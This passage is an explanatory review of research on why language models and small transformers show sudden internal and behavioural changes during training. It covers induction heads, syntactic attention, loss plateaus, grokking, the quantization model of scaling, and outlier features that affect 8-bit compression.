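To measure internal structure, they picked the best attention head for each type of grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention link joined a word to the word it depends on. To measure ability, they used BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model has to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself", so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

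The loss fell steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps in every run. At the start of this fall, the structure score rose sharply and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply shortly afterwards. Both transitions also appeared under continuous measures, so a scoring threshold does not explain them.

However, the strength of the structure did not predict grammatical accuracy across 25 separately trained BERT models. To find out whether the ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises:

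L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L₀ is the ordinary loss on masked words, and the sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Grammatical attention during training | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy |
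|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Models trained with the penalty on throughout did not form the structure, and their grammatical accuracy did not rise sharply. This is causal evidence that the ability depends on the structure, or on something closely tied to it that the penalty also affects. But an accuracy of 67 per cent is well above chance, so the models had another way to get many of the right answers. Rewarding the structure did not improve grammar and made general prediction much worse.

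The penalised models also had their own early drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a competing strategy that relies less on grammatical neighbours. When they lifted the penalty well before that point, the usual structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. When they lifted it much later, the structure never rose suddenly. The worst models were those whose penalty ended during the early drop. So the pathway a network develops can depend on what it learned first, even when the architecture and data are the same. The advantage of a brief penalty was small and faded with longer training.

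Ability sometimes comes before structure. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined grammatical agreement in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Most of these models learned the behaviour before the mechanism narrowed to fewer neurons. The three most important heads changed during training in every run, so there was again internal change while the score stayed stable.

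### Fifty runs of Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. This let them say more about how chance and size interact than Olsson and colleagues or Chen and colleagues could. *PolyPythias* (2025) had extended the original suite with 45 extra runs and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions, but single abilities turned out to be much less stable.

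In the main test, the prompt is a string followed by the same string without its last token. A run has the ability if, at the end of training, the model's most probable continuation is the missing token. For each successful run, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the point of emergence, the earliest step at which the model gets the answer right. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of training, moved to the earlier half if it succeeded or the later half if it failed, and kept halving the range. About eight tests cover all 154 checkpoints. This search works only if a model keeps an ability once it gains it, which they confirmed.

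All ten runs succeeded at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The rise could be gradual within that interval, because checkpoints after the first 1,000 steps are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1 per cent of training but about 2 billion tokens.

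To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and saved every head's attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but gave one head its later weights. The information at each position still came from the earlier network.
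3. They recorded how much the probability of the right token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They gave the 16 heads with the largest effects their later weights, all at the same time.

The last step recovered most of the ability. The earlier network could already do nearly everything else the task required, but its heads attended to the wrong positions. On the repetition prompt, two of the important heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, as in the induction circuit. Neither head was enough on its own, and patching more heads had a larger effect.

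Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who received an object. On the last task, one head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and most of it on the right answer, "Mary", afterwards. So an ability can also appear when a head shifts its attention from the wrong word to the right one. Many training runs never learned this task, even with models about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

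The patching result has some weaknesses. Baherwani and colleagues measured recovery on the same prompt they had used to choose the 16 most influential heads, which favours a large effect. Sixteen heads are also a third of the heads in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 4 per cent in the largest. The experiment shows that better attention patterns were enough to produce the answer at that stage of training, but not that learning these patterns is what had held the model back.

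Testing a single prompt also makes the ability look more unified than it is. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the lists of 16 important heads for two copying prompts shared six heads on average. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but far too few for a single fixed circuit. The comparison includes only the seven runs that solved every prompt. The perfect success rate at this size therefore applies to one prompt, and average accuracy over many prompts could rise more gradually.

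### When the correct pattern is known

For ordinary text, nobody can specify in advance where each head ought to look. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks with a known answer. In the linear-map task, a model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three of the old bits: 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay the same throughout training. In matrix form, the output is

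f(x) = Ax mod 2

where each row of A contains three ones, marking the positions that matter for one output bit.

Small one-layer transformers learned this task in steps. The total loss stayed flat for a long time, dropped suddenly, then stayed flat again. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the model learned one row of A, and two attention heads focused on the right positions at the same moment. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

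They then added a multiple of A to the attention scores, which pushed every head towards the correct positions. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task almost at once. On a harder version, in which each output depends on eight of the 16 bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with the added bias learned the task in under 1,000. This is causal evidence, which the patching experiment could not provide, that learning which positions to attend to was what held back training on this task.

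The difficulty depends on how many patterns are possible. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32.

In a second task, a cellular automaton, each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. This pattern is simple, but models found it much harder to learn in longer rows. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps, while a bias towards the relevant cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. Similarly, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model, the time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the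 context length.

Adding attention heads improved results on both tasks, perhaps because each head can detect a pattern separately. Adding layers helped on a version of the cellular automaton with many possible rules, but made the linear map harder to learn. A one-layer model learned the map reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps.

These tasks are simpler than language in that the right positions are the same for every example, whereas an induction head has to find a position that depends on the text. Baherwani and colleagues also note that all their Pythia models had fewer than 1 billion parameters and that the abilities they studied were elementary. It remains open whether attention patterns are also the bottleneck for complex reasoning in much larger models.

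### Why earlier learning can look like a size threshold

Suppose a circuit takes 400,000 steps to form in a small model, 200,000 in a medium one and 100,000 in a large one. If all three train for 143,000 steps, as the Pythia models do, only the large model will have the ability at the end. A graph of final scores against size will show a threshold between medium and large, although all three models would form the same circuit if they trained for long enough. Random differences between runs turn this threshold into a chance of success that rises with size, as Baherwani and colleagues observed on the repetition task.

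Larger models do not form every circuit sooner. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing of induction heads did not depend on size in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A formula with only two variables fitted their results closely, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values:

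training tokens needed ≈ 570,000 × (sequences per update)^0.63 × (tokens per sequence)^0.38

With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that induction will appear after about 0.8 billion tokens in a model of any size. The timing also varied little across three seeds. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) likewise disputes that the timing is random. It fitted a formula to five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction would appear in six others, with a median error of 5 per cent. This was not a demanding test, because five of the six were variants trained on the same data with duplicates removed.

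The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when any head first attended in the induction pattern. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the whole model gave the right answer to a particular prompt, which may need several heads to work together and to outweigh competing predictions. The basic circuit could form at the same point in training in models of every size, while larger models learn sooner to use it on harder prompts.

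A one-layer model does not form induction heads however long it trains. But when a larger model scores much higher than a smaller one at the end of training, researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the smaller model is unable to form the relevant circuit or has not formed it yet. They can test this by training the smaller model for longer, with several seeds, and checking whether the larger model's attention patterns appear in it.

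## Why does gradual training produce abrupt internal changes?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight slightly at every step, in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Researchers have four main explanations for how such small steps can lead to sudden changes:

- A mechanism may consist of parts that are useful only together.
- A smooth curve may be the sum of many small jumps.
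- A new mechanism may grow behind an old one before taking over.
- The data and the size of the network may determine which of several mechanisms develops.

All four can be true at once, but they differ on whether anyone could see a change coming.

### Parts that are useful only together

Suppose a network's output is the product of three weights, abc, and the target is 1. If b and c are close to zero, increasing a hardly changes the output, so training has little reason to increase it. The same is true of b and c. The resulting delay can be calculated:

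1. The error is half the squared difference from the target, ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent therefore increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc).
2. If all three weights start at the same value w, they stay equal, and each grows at the rate dw/dt = w²(1 − w³).
3. While w is small, the bracket is almost 1, so dw/dt ≈ w². The solution is w ≈ 1/(1/w₀ − t), where w₀ is the starting value.
4. From w₀ = 0.01, this gives w ≈ 1/(100 − t).

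Here t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. At t = 50, each weight has only doubled, to 0.02, and the output is 0.000008. Almost all of the output's rise comes just before t = 100.

With two weights, the output u = w² follows du/dt = 2u(1 − u), which gives an S-shaped logistic curve. From w = 0.01, it reaches its midpoint at t = ½ ln 9,999 ≈ 4.6. The times for one, two and three weights are:

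| Weights multiplied | Output reaches 0.1 | Output reaches 0.5 | Output reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every row, but the wait before it varies greatly. On a graph of the whole run, the three-weight curve looks like a vertical step. The starting value also matters much more with three weights. When w starts at 0.001, the midpoint comes after about 7 units of time with two weights and about 1,000 with three.

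The two-weight curve comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, who studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network learns each pattern in its data along its own S-shaped curve, and a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. The total error can therefore fall in several steps with plateaus between them. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, a nonlinear network behaved similarly, though they expected this to depend on the task. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) also finds that each plateau lengthens only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the weights' starting size, and that the move to the next plateau is quick.

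Real networks are less orderly. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), most exact results concern linear or similarly simplified networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the picture of plateaus and jumps best fits early learning and simple tasks. In large networks, noise and interactions between many weights blur the individual jumps.

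### Why attention is slow to learn

A similar problem slows the training of an attention head. Attending to the right word helps little until the network can use the information from that word, and the network is slow to learn how while the head spreads its attention over hundreds of words.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced this to a small mathematical model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the target is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model must learn the transformation and also learn to attend to the last vector. Let w be the strength of the learned transformation and g the last vector's lead over the others in attention score. Both start at zero, and early in training

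dw/dt ≈ (1 + g)/(T√d) and dg/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

At first, g does not grow because w is zero. Once w has grown a little, g begins to rise, and each then speeds up the other. Both rates contain T√d, so longer sequences and larger vectors should lengthen the plateau roughly in proportion to T√d. In simulations of this model, Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau's length grew as T^0.99 × d^0.49, almost exactly as predicted.

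The exponents were different in an ordinary two-layer transformer, where the plateau grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29. Changing the training algorithm or details of the task changed the exponents again. The theory correctly predicts which tasks will take longer, but finding out how much longer requires measuring the network in question.

Repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau before an ability appears. When the relevant vector appeared B times in a sequence, the plateau in the simplified model was about B times shorter. On a recall task that transformers usually solve with an induction head, repetition within the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner. But too much repetition led to strategies that failed on test data without repetition.

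Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, intervened on attention directly. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Every training step used new examples, so the network could not succeed by memorising.

The network soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss then stayed almost flat. During this plateau, the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. The network's outputs were highly repetitive. Its internal vectors at different positions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions).

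To test whether attention caused the delay, Gopalani and Hu changed different parts of the network:

| Change | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer |
| Start with finished attention and train the later layers | No significant plateau |
| Start with a finished MLP layer or finished embeddings and train the rest | Plateau remains |

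The last row is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' theory, even though in that theory the transformation starts to develop before attention does. Their equations also give a plateau when the transformation is complete from the start. The share of attention on the last vector, q, then grows as dq/dt ≈ q², the same equation as for three small weights. Since q starts at 1/T, this plateau lasts about T units of time, which is shorter than the original plateau but still long for long sequences.

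Gopalani and Hu also found highly similar internal vectors early in the training of larger language models. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the average similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This shows that the similarity is common, but they did not intervene on attention in these models, so it does not show that attention is the bottleneck there. The Pythia patching experiments give stronger evidence for the role of attention, because inserting later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint restored most of an ability.

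*What needs to go right for an induction head?* provides causal evidence that three parts of the induction circuit each develop smoothly but together produce a sudden drop in loss. Its experiments fixed chosen activations throughout training, so the network did not have to learn the corresponding part of the circuit. One of the three parts copies the answer to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed was easy.

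The same experiments suggest that a network's size could affect how quickly it learns. Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task when the other seven were switched off throughout training, but learning was slower than with all eight.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on the idea that a smooth loss curve averages over many sudden gains. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each either learned or not learned, and that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. The power law then follows in a few steps:

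1. Number the skills from most to least common. Skill k is needed for a share pₖ = k^−(α+1)/Z of all predictions, where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1.
2. A prediction has an average loss of ℓ₁ if the model lacks the necessary skill, and a lower loss of ℓ₀ if it has it.
3. A model with the n most common skills has an average loss of ℓ₀ + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) × (the sum of pₖ over all k above n).
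4. For large n, that sum is approximately n^−α/(αZ), so the loss above ℓ₀ shrinks as n^−α.
5. If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can hold n = N/C skills, and the loss above ℓ₀ shrinks as N^−α.

With α = 0.4, 32 per cent of predictions depend on the most common skill and 0.05 per cent depend on the hundredth most common, so learning the hundredth barely changes average performance.

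The theory also covers the number of training examples, D. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the loss above ℓ₀ shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this to models trained repeatedly on the same text. Repetition adds no examples of new rare skills, so extra parameters help less when unique text is scarce.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data with skills of this kind built in. Each of the 500 tasks was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits, and some tasks were much more common than others. As networks grew or trained longer, the average loss followed a power law, while the loss on individual tasks dropped suddenly. The measured exponents only roughly matched the theory's predictions (about 0.45 instead of 0.29 for training steps). The experiment shows that smooth scaling can arise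 from discrete skills, but not that it does so in language.

The evidence from language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. The losses also did not separate into the two groups one might expect if each prediction depended on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions rely on many skills at once. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Unless researchers can count the skills independently, they can explain any curve by attributing a sudden drop to one skill and a gradual decline to many.

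They tried to do so by grouping predictions that would change a small Pythia model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. They estimated that the group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, where the theory predicted −1.08. When they applied the method to the artificial data, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The match for language is therefore weak evidence.

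The scaling exponents don't clearly support the theory either. Michaud and colleagues found the exponents from earlier studies too messy to decide the question. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data gives nearly equal exponents for parameters (0.35) and data (0.37), whereas the theory predicts about 0.26 for data.

Even a perfect power law would not show that skills are discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents from a more general model, but suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although some depend on others. Michaud and colleagues call universal discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption". They trained only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops may be due to chance.

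There is better support for the weaker claim that the smooth loss curve hides some sudden changes, whether or not everything a model learns comes in discrete units. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured.

### One mechanism replacing another

A network can also change suddenly because a new mechanism replaces one that already works on the training data. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly but succeeds on new ones only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what happens in between.

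They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes over the training data).

The finished network uses trigonometry:

1. It represents each input as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113.
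2. Its attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum.
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies. With just one frequency, the best wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. With five, the right answer stands out clearly.

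When Nanda and colleagues kept only these five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the part of the MLP output that carries these frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

Knowing the mechanism let them build two progress measures, internal quantities that move before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it shows how well the trigonometric circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it shows how well the network can do by memorisation. Together they divide training into three phases:

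| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises; restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off; restricted loss keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network relies less and less on memorisation, even for the training pairs, although its score on them stays perfect. The new circuit grows gradually as it replaces the memorising mechanism, but the network's score on new pairs jumps only when what remains of that mechanism shrinks.

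The change depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, the network kept memorising and the trigonometric circuit did not seem to form. The amount of data also mattered. Networks that saw 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, those that saw 30 to 50 per cent grokked, and those that saw 60 per cent or more generalised at once.

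One explanation is that the general circuit can produce the same output with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the general circuit can handle more examples without larger weights. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked returns to memorising after further training on too little data.

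It is less clear how often this happens in language models, which see much of their training text only once or a few times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a delay similar to grokking in how models learn grammar. Early in pretraining, models did better on grammatical patterns they had seen than on ones they had not, and the gap later narrowed. This does not by itself show that one circuit replaced another.

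Delayed generalisation can also occur without a new reasoning circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers followed the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and that the delay came from connecting memorised facts to an existing circuit. It also describes cases where the test score improved late in training although no general circuit had formed. Researchers therefore have to examine the network to know whether one circuit replaced another during grokking.

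### How data and size affect which mechanism develops

The amount of data determined whether the modular addition network kept its memorising mechanism. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports the opposite shift in language models, which learned and used a rule, then lost it to a habit based on surface patterns. Whether this happened depended on how often the data supported the rule and on the ratio of training tokens to parameters, so size can affect which mechanism a model ends up with.

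In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used an abstract pattern task to test the effects of data and model size. Each prompt has three words in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new words, and the model has to complete the same pattern. The right answer is "dog" after "red blue blue cat dog" and "cat" after "red blue red cat dog".

A model could solve this by computing an abstract code for the rule that does not depend on the words. To test for such a code, Li and Webb did the following:

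1. They averaged the model's activations at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. The averages keep what the prompts have in common and remove most of what is specific to each word.
2. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, without changing any words. For ABB prompts, they did the reverse.
3. They counted how often the model then gave the answer that the other rule required. They call this share the flip rate.

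A high flip rate is causal evidence that the model uses an abstract code. When models first reached 95 per cent accuracy, the flip rate varied greatly with the training data:

| Words in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The models with ten rules also had longer patterns, so the number of rules may not be the only reason for the difference between the two middle rows. Still, the table shows that models with the same accuracy can use different mechanisms.

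The difference affects how models behave on unusual prompts. In another experiment, some words appeared only in the A role during training and others only in the B role. Models trained on a small vocabulary with these fixed roles did well on ordinary test prompts but failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Models trained on a large vocabulary passed both tests.

Li and Webb then compared two sizes of transformer on the 50-word task. The large one had 12 layers and 85.9 million parameters, and the small one had 2 layers and 0.53 million.

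| Model | Flip rate when accuracy converged | When the abstract code appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 0% | After about 6.5 times as many steps as accuracy took |
| 2 layers | 96% | Together with accuracy |

The small model needed more training to solve the task, but it learned the abstract mechanism directly. The large model solved the task sooner with a different mechanism, which changed later while its accuracy stayed high. Li and Webb attribute this to the small model's lack of capacity for the other solution. So a larger model does not always adopt the more general mechanism first, and a small model can contain a mechanism that a larger one with the same accuracy lacks.

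The two models differed in depth, width and number of heads, so the experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. It is also unclear what the large model did at first. Li and Webb describe its early solution as statistical, but individual words in this task carry no information about the rule. The model may have computed the rule in a way that depended on the particular words, and this intervention would not detect that.

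The abstract mechanism could develop without attention. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a network made only of MLP layers reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many steps as a transformer to solve the task. Delay may therefore have causes other than slow learning of attention.

### Training time, size and early warning

The four explanations draw on different kinds of evidence and suggest different warning signs:

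| Explanation | Where the evidence comes from | Possible early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts useful only together | Training time | The parts change while the loss is flat |
| Many small jumps | Model size, data and training time | How often the training text requires the skill |
| One mechanism replacing another | Training time, with limited data | The new circuit gets stronger before the test score rises |
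| Data and size affect the mechanism | Both, but only two sizes | Accuracy gives none; tests on which the mechanisms give different answers may |

In the three-weight example, 1/w starts at 100 and falls by one per unit of time. Someone who measured it at t = 20 and t = 40 would get 80 and 60, and could predict a jump near t = 100, even though the output at those times would be only 0.000002 and 0.000005. But they would need to know which weights matter and that those weights multiply. In a real network, researchers usually learn this by studying the finished circuit, as Nanda and colleagues did. Even with their progress measures, they could not predict when the jump would come, and its timing differed between random seeds.

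Michaud and colleagues assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it entirely. If so, a model too small for a skill contains no early form of it to measure, and researchers would have to forecast the skill from the training data instead. They suggest that researchers could do this by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. In their theory, larger models keep the skills of smaller ones and only add new ones, but they acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

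The best-known graphs of emergent abilities plot scores against total training compute, which combines model size and training time. Zucchet and colleagues point out that such graphs cannot show whether an ability appeared because the model was larger, trained for longer, or both.

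## Can the same change be sudden in model size and smooth in loss?

Plotting an ability against pretraining loss instead of model size, as Du and colleagues did, can change where the ability seems to appear and how suddenly. The same is true of changes inside the network. In many large transformers, a few dimensions of the internal vectors hold values far larger than the rest. The literature on model compression calls these dimensions outlier features, though "feature" here means only a dimension, not a recognisable concept. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported that the outliers spread to every layer abruptly as models grew, but gradually as perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell. Later experiments produced models with the same size and nearly the same loss but very different outliers.

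### Why a few large values break 8-bit compression

To save memory, developers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. The simplest method is called absmax:

1. Find the largest absolute value, m, in a set of numbers.
2. Multiply every number by 127/m and round it, which gives a whole number from −127 to 127.
3. Calculate with these whole numbers, then undo the scaling.

In the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, ordinary dimensions usually had values between −3.5 and 3.5. If m is 3.5, neighbouring whole numbers stand for values 0.03 apart. A single outlier of 60, which is typical of their largest model, widens that gap to 0.47. The ordinary values are then all rounded to the 15 whole numbers from −7 to 7, and any value between about −0.24 and 0.24 becomes zero.

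A separate scale for each token does not solve the problem, because the outliers occupy the same few dimensions at most tokens. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept those dimensions, about 0.1 per cent of the total, in 16 bits and compressed the rest. Their 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 both before and after this compression, whereas absmax compression raised it to 19.08.

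They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at 6 per cent of positions in the text. No model had more than seven of these. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 per cent.

Small models relied on outliers too. The smallest, a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had one outlier feature, and removing it lowered the largest attention weight from an average of 45 per cent to 19 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing all seven outlier features lowered it from 37 to 16 per cent. Larger models had more outliers, in more layers and with larger values, but this looks more like an existing mechanism strengthening and spreading than a new one replacing it.

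### Ten models on two axes

Dettmers and colleagues examined four versions of GPT-2, five models from Meta, and GPT-J, an open model from the group EleutherAI. Sorted by perplexity on web text, their results were:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
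| Meta | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Meta | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Meta | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Their first plot shows the change against model size. They describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers affected rises from 65 to 100 per cent and the share of positions from 35 to 75 per cent. (Their detailed results give lower starting values of 62 and 28 per cent.) Their second plot shows the same change against perplexity, and they describe it as a gradual exponential. They conclude that nothing about the change is sudden, and that researchers might be able to detect such features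 in advance from trends in smaller models.

The number of outlier features supports the choice of perplexity over model size as the measure of scale. The number never falls as perplexity improves, but it can fall as models get larger. Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model has four outlier features, while the slightly larger GPT-2 has two.

The evidence on the share of layers is weaker. The two models on either side of the supposed threshold, GPT-J and Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, come from different developers. Among Meta's models, the share rises from 52 to 100 per cent between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, a much wider gap in size, and there is only one model of each size. The share also jumps whether it is plotted against size or perplexity. On logarithmic scales, the step from GPT-J to Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model covers about 2 per cent of the range of sizes and 4 per cent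 of the range of perplexities. The perplexity plot looks gradual partly because of the curve drawn through the points.

Within one family of models trained in the same way, loss falls smoothly as size increases, so plotting against loss instead of size only stretches some parts of the graph and squeezes others. A change may look wider or narrower, but a true discontinuity would remain. When the models come from several families, plotting against loss also reorders them, which can turn a zigzag into a steady trend.

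The failure of compression does not closely track the spread of outliers either. Compressing Meta's models with a finer version of absmax raised their perplexity by 40 per cent at 125 million parameters, by 4 to 6 per cent at 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion, and by 32 per cent at 13 billion. Dettmers and colleagues saw a clearer threshold in OPT, another family of Meta models, whose accuracy on four tests began to collapse at 6.7 billion parameters.

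### Large models without the cliff

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, asked whether this collapse came from size or from the way developers had trained the models. Compression did little harm to their 410-million-parameter models, so they moved to 6 billion parameters. They trained one architecture from scratch many times and varied four settings:

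- weight decay, the pressure towards small weights
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used for each update
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

They then compressed each model to 8 bits and measured the average loss of accuracy on eight tests:

| Setting | Least damage | More damage |
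|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.1: 0.09% loss | 0.001: 1.36% loss |
| Clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | On: no loss | Off: 1.36% loss |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16: no loss | fp16: 1.73% loss |
| Dropout | None: no loss | Rate of 0.4: 0.27% loss |

Finally, they combined the best settings to fully train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest scored 77.31 per cent before compression and 77.39 per cent after. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, had lost about 42 per cent of its accuracy. The sharp drop in accuracy is therefore not an inevitable result of size.

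However, Ahmadian and colleagues did not reproduce the collapse seen in OPT. With their worst recipe, compression lowered performance by 1.73 per cent, and about half of that drop came from a single test. The experiment shows that these settings affect how much performance a model loses when compressed, but not which of Meta's choices caused OPT's collapse. Architecture may also have contributed, but they kept it fixed and so did not test its effect.

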